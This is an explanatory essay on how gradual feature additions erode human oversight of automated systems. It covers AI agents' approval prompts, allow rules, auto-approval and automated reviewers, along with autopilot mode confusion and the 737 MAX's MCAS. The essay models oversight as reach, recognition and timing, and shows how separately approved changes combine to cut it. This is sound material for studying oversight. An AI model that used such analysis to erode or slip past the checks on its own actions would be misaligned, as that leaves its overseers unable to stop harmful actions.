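# How Gradual Feature Additions Erode Human Oversight of Automated Systems

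## What human oversight consists of and how small changes reduce it

Human oversight of an automated system is a person's ability to see what the system does, recognise a harmful action, and stop or reverse it in time. Airline pilots oversee autopilots, trading desks oversee the programs that place their orders, and programmers oversee AI agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps. An organisation can end oversight in one open decision or reduce it gradually through small changes, such as a new feature, a wider permission, or a different default setting. Someone approves each change, usually for a decent reason, but together the changes may leave far less oversight than anyone would have accepted in a single decision.

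With AI agents, most of these changes concern a few controls. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. An allow rule is a stored permission that lets a class of actions, such as running a project's tests, go ahead without a prompt. Auto-approval is a setting that lets actions go ahead without asking the user. A default is the setting that applies when the user hasn't chosen one, so changing it changes oversight for every such user. An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Two more terms come from older kinds of automation. A system's mode is the state that determines how it behaves in response to a given input or situation, and its authority is how large an effect it may have before a person or a limit stops it.

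### Reach, recognition and timing

For a person to stop a harmful action, the action has to reach a person, the person has to recognise it as harmful, and the stop has to come in time. Each of these has a probability, and the chance of stopping the action is their product:

chance of stopping = reach × recognition × timing

Reach is related to but different from the review share, the fraction of a system's actions that a person examines before they take effect. Well-aimed approval prompts might show a person only 5 percent of an agent's actions and still include most of the harmful ones. The catch rate measures recognition. It is the fraction of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Timing depends on how quickly the damage becomes permanent and on the time to stop, which runs from the start of a harmful action until someone halts it. An approval prompt makes timing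 nearly perfect, because the action waits for the reviewer's answer.

A hypothetical company's agent starts with a reach of 0.9, recognition of 0.5 and timing of 0.8. Three teams then each make one improvement. The permissions team adds allow rules for commands that users nearly always approve. The interface team collapses the agent's long output into a one-line summary. The infrastructure team makes the agent much faster.

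| Change | Factor affected | Cut in that factor | Chance of stopping a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | none | 0.36 |
| New allow rules | Reach, 0.9 to 0.6 | 33% | 0.24 |
| One-line summaries | Recognition, 0.5 to 0.35 | 30% | 0.168 |
| Faster agent | Timing, 0.8 to 0.5 | 38% | 0.105 |

Every team can truthfully report a cut of about a third. Together they have removed 71 percent of the oversight.

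The order of the changes also affects how large each one looks. Coming last, the faster agent lowers the chance of stopping a harmful action by 6.3 percentage points. If it had come first, it would have lowered that chance by 13.5 points, from 0.36 to 0.225. This is the effect of a moving baseline, the habit of comparing each change only with the version just before it. The more oversight has already been lost, the smaller the next loss appears. However, the company's oversight was never strong. Out of a hundred harmful actions, 64 got through at the start and about 90 get through at the end. That is a 40 percent rise, which sounds less dramatic than the equally correct figure of a 71 percent drop in the chance of stopping one.

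Multiplying reach, recognition and timing is exact if one measures recognition only among the actions that reach a person, and timing only among the actions that the person recognises. But changing one factor can change the others. A person who sees fewer prompts may pay more attention to each one. If cutting reach from 0.9 to 0.6 raised recognition from 0.5 to 0.75, the product would stay the same. Other changes reduce several factors at once. A terse summary can both hide the harmful step and slow down the person who finally suspects it, and long practice at approving harmless actions can dull both attention and skill. The product also gives equal weight to a garbled comment and a deleted customer database. It does not include volume either, although an agent that does ten times as much work at the same error rate lets through ten times as much harm.

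The human check is usually one of several protections. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which a hazard must pass through holes in several barriers before it does damage. He argues that if the barriers are independent and each seldom fails, the chance that all of them fail at once is extremely small, though he adds that real barriers often depend on one another. Reach, recognition and timing are all parts of a single barrier, so if any one of them fails, the barrier fails. A company with good backup protections can tolerate a weak human check, as long as nobody has reduced those protections because a human is checking.

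### Why no one decides on the total

Approving each of a series of changes is not the same as approving their combined effect. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn, in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), described this as a market failure. His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were the most reliable transport in bad weather, but they were slow and uncomfortable, and many travellers went by car, bus or air whenever they could. Revenue fell short and the line shut in May 1959. This dismayed the commuters, who had only ever decided how to travel on a given day. Kahn's general point is that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into a large decision X, the same hundred people might still have voted against X. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of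 Small Decisions*, extended the idea to environmental policy, with examples including the loss of prime farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. In software, a user might click "always allow" to be rid of one prompt that afternoon, and a product team that adds up such clicks may conclude that users want fewer prompts in general.

The combined effect of small changes is even harder to see when different people are responsible for them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) includes a causal tree for the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers had let too many people aboard. Operations managers had moved the ship to a different port and pressed for speed. People in separate departments were each saving money in their own area, and none of them could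 judge the state of defences that also depended on what the others did.

Rasmussen's explanation places the possible ways of doing a job between three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. People constantly try small variations, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Management pressure for efficiency pushes the work away from economic failure, and the wish to save effort pushes it away from overload, so behaviour migrates towards the limit of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns counter this movement only for as long as someone keeps them up.

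He added that in a system with several defences, breaching one has no immediate, visible effect, so how far one person can safely go depends on which defences other people have already breached. For example, speeding up an agent does little harm while it must still wait for approval before every risky command. Once another team removes the approval prompts, whether anyone can intervene depends on the agent's speed.

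The benefits of a change, meanwhile, are immediate and easy to count. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* builds its account of "drift into failure" around this imbalance. In drift, normal people doing normal work, under pressure from scarcity and competition, slowly move operations towards the edge of their safety envelope in small steps. Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail, which needed regular greasing, gave way. The table shows how the interval between greasings changed. Its last two columns are calculated from Dekker's figures, with the lower end of the manufacturer's recommendation as the starting point.

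| Year | What changed | Flight hours between greasings | Increase on the previous interval | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300 to 350 | none | 1 |
| 1985 | Greasing at every second "B check" | 700 | 133% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | B checks became less frequent | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1988 | Greasing moved to every eighth "A check" | 1,000 | 0% | 3.3 |
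| 1991 | A checks became less frequent | 1,200 | 20% | 4 |
| 1994 | A checks became less frequent again | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | Greasing every eight months | about 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

In 1987, 1991 and 1994, the change was to a general maintenance check, and the greasing changed with it. In the same way, a new default changes the settings of every user who relies on it. The last column shows what the planners would have seen if they had used a fixed reference, which is a named earlier version that every later version is compared with.

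With the regulator's agreement, the interval for a separate wear inspection grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, and technicians did not have to record the wear they measured. The airline could therefore count the hours it saved but had no running record of the wear. Dekker does not claim that the written interval fully explains the failure. The screw recovered from the ocean floor also showed no evidence of adequate grease from the previous scheduled greasing.

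*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) revisits the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 when the O-rings, rubber-like seals in a booster joint, failed. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. Thirteen months into the study, she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three followed the rules. In the archive she found a repeated cycle in which engineers noted O-ring damage after a flight, officially acknowledged it as a possible danger, analysed it and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Once a safe flight had followed, the accepted level of damage became a precedent for the next decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and described the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

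Formal review did not break the cycle. In 1985 managers placed a launch constraint on the boosters, an official status for serious safety problems, and then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. Each waiver was a signed and recorded exception with an extra engineering review behind it, though outsiders later took the waivers for negligence. As the risk assessments rose through the tiers of review, thick packages of charts shrank to two pages, and day-long arguments to ten minutes.

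The four theories overlap, but Rasmussen and Vaughan differ on the remedy. Rasmussen thought the most promising one was to make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it. Vaughan's evidence is less encouraging, because NASA's engineers knew about the O-ring damage but their idea of what was acceptable had shifted. If a company's staff have come to regard an unattended agent as normal, they may see a chart of falling oversight as evidence of progress.

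### Spotting drift before an accident

All of these accounts start from a failure and work backwards, which is a serious weakness. Grøtan, in *The Stratified And Dialectical Anatomy Of Organizational Resilience*, grants that ideas like the normalisation of deviance are powerful for explaining failures in retrospect, but finds them "very difficult to spot in action". An organisation that never had a disaster may have relaxed a similar list of rules, but few people look for such cases. Many longer maintenance intervals are presumably improvements. Some disasters may also have no detectable drift behind them. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 to challenge the assumption that every failure reflects an error that someone could in principle have foreseen.

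Hopkins argues that hindsight distorts judgement when the aim is to assign blame but is useful when the aim is prevention. An investigator looks for conditions without which the accident would not have happened, and need not claim that they made it inevitable. This is a fair defence of accident investigation, but it gives less support to a general theory of drift, which is supposed to apply to systems that have not failed yet. Simulation gives that theory a little more support. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's map into a system dynamics model and reproduces the migration he described under a variety of scenarios. The forces he named are therefore enough to produce drift in a simulation, but this does not show how often they do so in a real company.

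An account of eroding oversight has to make predictions before anything goes wrong to meet Grøtan's objection. If the account is right, testers who plant harmful actions in successive versions of a system should find that people eventually stop a much smaller share of them than in an early version, even though most neighbouring versions differ only slightly. The share should fall faster where separate teams control reach, recognition and timing, and where the company measures speed and convenience but not missed harms. It should fall more slowly where someone keeps comparing new versions with the early one. If the share holds steady or rises as prompts disappear, the account is wrong about that system, and the prompts were helping people catch few harmful actions.

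### Oversight that is lost and oversight that has moved

Oversight can change form without shrinking, so counting prompts is not enough to show whether it has declined. In an invented example, a programmer approves every command an agent issues. Reach is 0.9 and timing is perfect, but the commands arrive one by one without context, and the programmer recognises only 40 percent of the harmful ones. The chance of stopping a harmful action is therefore 0.36. The programmer then switches to watching the whole task and interrupting when something looks wrong. Reach drops to 0.7 because nobody watches all the time, and timing drops to 0.7 because the agent no longer waits. But seeing the whole task raises recognition to 0.75, so the chance of stopping a harmful action is 0.37, almost the same as before.

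The result depends heavily on whether the agent's action can be undone. An edit to a file under version control is easy to reverse, so a late interruption is still useful. A payment or a database deletion may become irreversible within a second. If timing for such actions falls to 0.1, the chance of stopping them falls to about 0.05, and oversight of them is mostly lost. An average over all actions would hide this loss, so the comparison has to be made separately for reversible and irreversible actions.

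Replacing a human check with an automated reviewer reduces human oversight in the strict sense unless a person can see what the reviewer allowed and overrule it. This is true even if the system becomes safer, as it may, since the reviewer may well block more harmful actions than a tired person did.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides terms for these shifts, based on the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads, and may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and stop everything at once with an emergency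 off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

Their central claim is that autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. They illustrate this by describing one agent, with the same model, tools and research request, at all five levels. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple jobs. This undercuts the common excuse that better models inevitably bring less oversight. The levels are an imperfect measure of *human* oversight, though. They define a user as a human or another AI, so an agent whose "approver" is a second agent sits at the approver level with no person involved. They also list rubber-stamping by disengaged approvers as an open problem, and an approver who accepts every request without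 checking it contributes very little recognition.

The boundaries between levels are also blurry. Each allow rule removes one class of actions from the approver's review, so a user who stores enough of them becomes an observer without having chosen to. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate that could catch this. An outside body would issue the certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate and would need renewal whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. They would also allow quicker renewal for minor updates, based on the approval of a prior version. This is sensible for any single update, but over a long series of updates it would bring back the moving baseline.

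## Autopilot modes and the pilot's shift from flying to supervising

Over most of a century, manufacturers extended airliner autopilots to one flying task after another, and regulators approved the additions. The pilot's job changed from moving the controls to choosing what the automation should do and checking that it did so. The table lists the main additions, roughly in the order they reached airliners.

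| Addition | What it took over | What it left the pilot to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude hold | Keeping the wings level and the nose steady | Steer, climb, descend and correct drift |
| Altitude hold | The constant small corrections that keep an aircraft at one height | Choose the height, and notice if the aircraft leaves it |
| Autothrottle | Moving the throttles to hold a chosen speed or thrust | Choose the speed, and check that the system is holding it |
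| Automatic landing | Following radio beams down to the runway, even in fog | Check the equipment, and abandon the landing if something fails |
| Flight management computer | Navigating the route and calculating climbs and descents | Type in the route, revise it, and predict what the computer will do next |
| Flight-envelope protection | Preventing stalls and extreme angles, if necessary by limiting the pilot's own commands | Know which protections apply at the moment |

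There were good reasons for these additions. An autopilot does not tire on a ten-hour flight, and automatic landing, which British European Airways first used with passengers in 1965, meant fog stopped fewer flights. But the tasks in the right-hand column are easier to neglect than moving a control. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111* describes an early example. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew was circling near Miami while dealing with a landing gear fault. They accidentally disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft sank so slowly that nobody noticed before it hit the Everglades.

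Automation also took people off the flight deck. A long-distance airliner of the early 1950s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the last two unnecessary. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems until computers took over the routine adjustments and put the warnings on a central screen. Airlines wanted to save a salary on every flight, and manufacturers argued that two pilots could handle the remaining work. American pilots' unions objected, but a presidential task force concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had already flown with two pilots for years. The Eastern crew had included a flight engineer. European regulators have since studied leaving one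 pilot at the controls for part of the cruise.

### How a crew loses track of the mode

Early autopilots were either on or off, but modern ones have many modes, and the same knob or button can do different things in each. Mode confusion occurs when pilots are wrong about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review of twenty years of research, dates the first reports of such errors on modern flight decks to the late 1980s and lists poor feedback and pilots' inadequate understanding of the automation among the main causes.

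Two researchers at Ohio State University, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, used the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 to explain how this happens:

1. The pilot made an ordinary selection, setting a lower target altitude during the approach.
2. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. That close to a target, selecting a lower altitude also switched the system into "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by lowering the nose.
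3. The display indicated the new mode, but a pilot who expected only a new target had little reason to look for it.
4. The crew carried on as if the previous mode still applied. They discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods had to infer what the pilot believed, so the third step is partly conjecture. The design problem is clearer, since the aircraft had at least three ways of entering open descent, including two that involved pulling different knobs. Pilots had to remember all of them, though each might have seemed convenient to its designer.

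Some mode changes need no action from the pilot. The system may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep it within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot could select a rate of climb that the engines could not sustain. As the speed fell, the system would switch to a mode that protected the speed and gave up the selected rate. The switch is a sensible protection, but the aircraft is no longer doing what the pilot asked, and the main sign of this is a change in a small label.

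### What pilots knew about their automation

To find out how common such surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown it for an average of 944 hours. They were asked for specific occasions when the flight management system had surprised them, and 28 of their reports described mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 reports concerned data entry, largely because the pilots had to work with three slightly different versions of the software. Each version was presumably meant to improve on the last, but one would reject a format that another accepted, often when the pilot was short of time. In some cases this contributed to aircraft breaking altitude limits.

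The researchers used the questionnaire to collect reports of problems, and only 15 percent of the pilots replied, so these counts don't measure how often an average pilot was confused. The researchers also watched ten crews train for the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews learned standard procedures quickly, but even in the late sessions they had trouble keeping track of uncommanded mode changes and getting out of certain modes.

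Sarter and Woods ran a more controlled test in which 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced in automated cockpits, with about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around problems from the earlier studies and asked the pilots questions along the way. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

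| Question or situation | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on? | 4 disconnected the autothrottle straight away, and 16 left out that step |
| How would you leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the landing beams? | 3 knew all three methods, and 7 knew none |
| Which two mode indications should appear during the takeoff roll? | 5 named both, and 3 named neither |
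| At what altitude does the "go-around" mode, for abandoning a landing, become available? | 5 knew |

The takeoff answer matters because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle could push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Three of the 16 realised their omission when asked directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe. The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at it. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of a gap in their knowledge.

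The 20 pilots were volunteers in a scenario built to expose gaps, and some of the results come from what they said rather than what they did. They also flew with an instructor rather than a colleague who might have caught a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the gaps existed, but not how often they endangered a flight. The trained pilots with line experience did clearly better on only three of the tasks. They were also more likely to choose simpler modes when they were low and busy, which is sensible with a system one does not fully understand.

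### Air Inter 148: one knob for two kinds of descent

Sarter and Woods described a cockpit display on which a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees. This similarity may already have contributed to a crash. On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain during its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation, in the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, identified the pivotal event as a descent at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

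Pilots of the A320 could set a descent in feet per minute, using vertical speed mode, or in degrees, using flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a separate button in the middle of the panel switched between them. The crew had planned a descent at 3.3 degrees, which the window would have displayed as "-3.3", while a setting of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

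The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains why the designers arranged the controls this way. They paired each vertical mode with a matching horizontal one: vertical speed with compass heading, as in older aircraft, and flight path angle with the aircraft's track, so that the second pair described the actual path through the air. Using one button to switch between two consistent pairs makes sense. Sharing a knob is also reasonable, because the pilot uses only one vertical mode at a time.

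Together, these choices hid the change in what the number meant. A pilot could turn the knob and start the descent in one movement without touching the mode button. The digits were three times as large as the label that showed the mode. The Commission argued that people under pressure drop the steps that seem least essential to the result they want, which here was to get the aircraft down. Both pilots were new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. They had also just changed their approach plan and were busy lining up with the runway.

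The aircraft crashed about 45 seconds after it began to descend. At 800 feet per minute it would have lost about 600 feet in that time, but it lost more than 2,000. It also sped up, and 28 seconds before the crash the captain extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the aircraft was accelerating.

The Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply. It judged a misunderstanding about the mode, or an error in setting the value, "quite probable", and a fault in the control panel "very improbable". It could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the panel's layout and the accident, and it also criticised the crew for leaving out required callouts and altitude checks. But it found that pilots in A320 training made many errors of this kind, and that some persisted in airline service. The manufacturer could fix the ambiguity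 easily. The FAA reports that an update after the accident added two zeros, so that the same vertical speed would appear as "-3300".

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

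The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot at the controls selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down. However, the crew had already set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was now below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the throttles back to idle. In flight level change mode, moving the throttles by hand put the autothrottle into "hold", which leaves the throttles where they are and does not control the speed. The pilot then lowered the nose and the aircraft descended with its engines still at idle.

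Hold mode exists because an autothrottle that pushes back when a pilot moves the levers is dangerous, for example when the pilot is abandoning a takeoff. The 777 could also restore thrust automatically if it became too slow, but this useful protection did not work in hold. Pilots who had learned that the autothrottle controlled the speed could easily assume that it always would, and the combination of features hid the exception. A third pilot, sitting behind the other two, also failed to notice the change of mode.

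The NTSB attributed the accident primarily to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and were slow to abandon the landing. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB said this "increased the likelihood of mode error" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013*). The Flight Safety Foundation notes that by the time the crew decided to climb away, the aircraft no longer had the performance to do so.

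In both accidents the information was in front of the pilots throughout, so reach was close to 1. But the pilots in one accident never recognized the problem, and those in San Francisco recognized it too late to act. More displays of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The pilots needed something that made the wrong descent rate or the falling speed hard to miss.

### What the 2013 review found

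A 1996 FAA report had already identified mode awareness as a weakness. A joint group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, later updated that work using accident and incident reports, interviews, and records from observers on normal flights. The group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) found mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents it reviewed. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over in more than half. They made errors flying by hand in over 60 percent.

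These categories overlap, and because all of the figures describe flights that had already gone wrong, they cannot show how much automation adds to the risk of an ordinary flight. After 1996 some airlines told pilots to call out every mode change, a remedy that is quick to adopt and easy to audit. The observers' records show that correct callouts did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. Crews that avoided it did so by anticipating what the aircraft would do next, and several airlines admitted that they had focused on the modes at the expense of the flight path. An approval prompt could fail in the same way if a user reads the command correctly but does not work out what it will do.

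The working group also found that "add-on" features and retrofits in older aircraft had made the pilot's job more complex and sometimes caused confusion. This is the review's most direct support for the idea that additions that are each reasonable on their own can erode oversight, although the group did not measure how much each addition contributed.

It was equally concerned that accident studies overlook what pilots do well. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first entered it into the computer, and crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Almost all of those flights ended safely, and hardly anyone collects data on the problems pilots prevent. An airline that counted only pilots' errors would therefore underestimate what it would lose by reducing their role.

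The group recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback in the longer term. It also wanted airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, because trainers feared that manual skills were fading, though few had direct evidence. An advisory committee addressed policy in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, which it adopted unanimously. In November 2022 the FAA issued AC 120-123, an advisory circular on flightpath management that treats hand flying, using the autopilot and monitoring as parts of a single task. Its main change was to shift the emphasis from operating the automation correctly to controlling where the aircraft goes. The circular is addressed to airlines and is not binding. It can help pilots work with confusing modes, but it does not remove those modes from existing aircraft.

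### Fewer accidents, despite weaker oversight

These problems do not mean that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group called commercial aviation the safest transport system in the world and gave automated flight systems significant credit. An industry programme founded in 1998 reported an 83 percent fall in the US fatality rate by 2007. Envelope protection also helped US Airways Flight 1549 land on the Hudson River in 2009 after it lost both engines to birds. But engines, simulators, training and air traffic procedures also improved over the same decades, so the overall accident rate cannot show how much of the gain came from automation.

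Ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, offer a clearer comparison. According to the FAA, the United States averaged 2.8 such accidents a year in the five years before 1975, when the agency began requiring the equipment on large airliners. There were none in 1975, two in each of the next two years, one in 1978, and only three more before the Strasbourg crash. Air Inter had not installed the system on its A320s, partly because early versions had produced many false alarms in French trials. The system might well have alerted the pilots to the danger they had missed.

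Safety can improve even while human oversight gets worse. In a hypothetical example, if automation cuts the number of dangerous situations from 100 to 20 per million flights, but crews miss 25 percent of them instead of 10 percent, the number missed still falls from 10 to 5. A regulator looking only at accidents would see a success and might never learn that crews had become two and a half times as likely to miss a dangerous situation. The working group added that today's low accident rates make it hard to justify spending on further safety improvements, which leaves the weaker oversight in place. The tradeoff becomes much worse if the automation starts to create dangerous situations of its own, as MCAS later did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

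## How the 737 MAX's MCAS gained authority during design

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. While developing the aircraft, Boeing more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move a control surface and let it act at lower speeds. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. On each flight, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

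### What MCAS did and why the aircraft had it

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser, with a hinged flap, the elevator, along its rear edge. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose. For longer-lasting adjustments, which pilots call trim, a motor tilts the whole stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator can no longer counteract it.

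In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The control column felt lighter than US regulations allow in hard turns and near a stall, when the wings lose lift.

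Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. MCAS solved it by tilting the stabiliser to lower the nose, so the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The FAA (2020) notes that airliners do not normally fly in the conditions MCAS was meant for, but the MAX could not meet the regulations without it.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

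Boeing originally intended MCAS for hard turns at high speed. It activated only when the angle of attack and the G-force, the extra weight people feel in such a turn, were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

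The larger movement made sense because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. But an aircraft can stall at low speed without turning hard, so MCAS could no longer require high G-force at those speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the change as an extension to "1g" flight, in which people feel only their normal weight. A false angle-of-attack reading could therefore trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

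The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. After a pilot used and released the electric trim switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it would move the stabiliser again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each activation was limited to 2.5 degrees, but MCAS added the same movement wherever the stabiliser already was, so repeated activations could exceed 2.5 degrees in total.

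Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false activation and assumed they would do so within four seconds, based on FAA guidance that allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered manageable. If the original version moved it at the same rate, it would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in 2.2 seconds, and a slower reaction would have allowed no further movement. Boeing kept the four-second assumption under the new limit, although a pilot who took ten seconds would now face the full 2.5 degrees.

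Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer to react. In a 2012 simulator test of a runaway stabiliser, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. An engineer asked whether Boeing should give the failure that rating, since not all pilots might recognise it in time. Under FAA safety principles, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so that rating would have been a strong argument against having MCAS rely on one sensor. Boeing kept the lower "hazardous" rating because it assumed pilots would have training and work as a team. The ten-second result appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no indication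 that anyone had told the FAA about it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the pilot reaction times the FAA used. Test pilots know which fault is coming, but airline pilots do not. The review also questioned a calculation in the safety assessment. A hazardous failure could have a probability of at most one in ten million, but Boeing assumed only a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. Boeing multiplied this chance by the system's own failure probability, so the system had to meet a standard of only one in ten thousand. This was not normal industry practice. Both accidents happened soon after ordinary takeoffs.

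### Which documents changed

Boeing updated its engineering requirements when MCAS gained authority, but much of the other paperwork still described or assumed a more limited system.

| Document or assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Engineering requirements | Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, dated 30 March 2016 |
| Safety assessment | Boeing stopped at Revision C, which covered only high speeds |
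| Pilot reaction time | Boeing kept the four-second assumption |
| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
| Pilot training | Boeing kept its target of computer-based training without a simulator |
| Flight crew manual | Boeing removed MCAS from the draft, with the FAA's permission |

Boeing did not revise its safety assessment because it considered high-speed flight the more dangerous case. It also did not update its analysis of combined failures when it added MCAS, because it had already rated the worst case, losing one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave false readings, as catastrophic. It therefore missed the possibility that false readings from one sensor could be catastrophic on their own.

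A few hours after managers approved the new version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove it from the manual, saying it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

Other FAA staff knew more. Boeing says it told the agency about the low-speed function many times and that FAA personnel saw it in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned it. However, the people deciding what pilots needed to know did not have a full account of what MCAS could now do.

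### Delegation and fragmented review

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review after the second crash, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The members found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for approving changes to an existing aircraft. They concluded that this process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. In a covering letter, the chair, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication had contributed as MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

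The process covered each change and any parts of the aircraft that the change affected. One gap was that it did not require anyone to review existing parts that the change depended on. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they received no new scrutiny, even though MCAS relied on their readings.

Boeing had also prepared many of its documents by revising those for the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several files. Separate groups at the FAA each received part of that description. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that specialists who understood the whole function would probably have asked for a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The FAA produced 88 of these papers on the MAX, but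 none specifically about MCAS.

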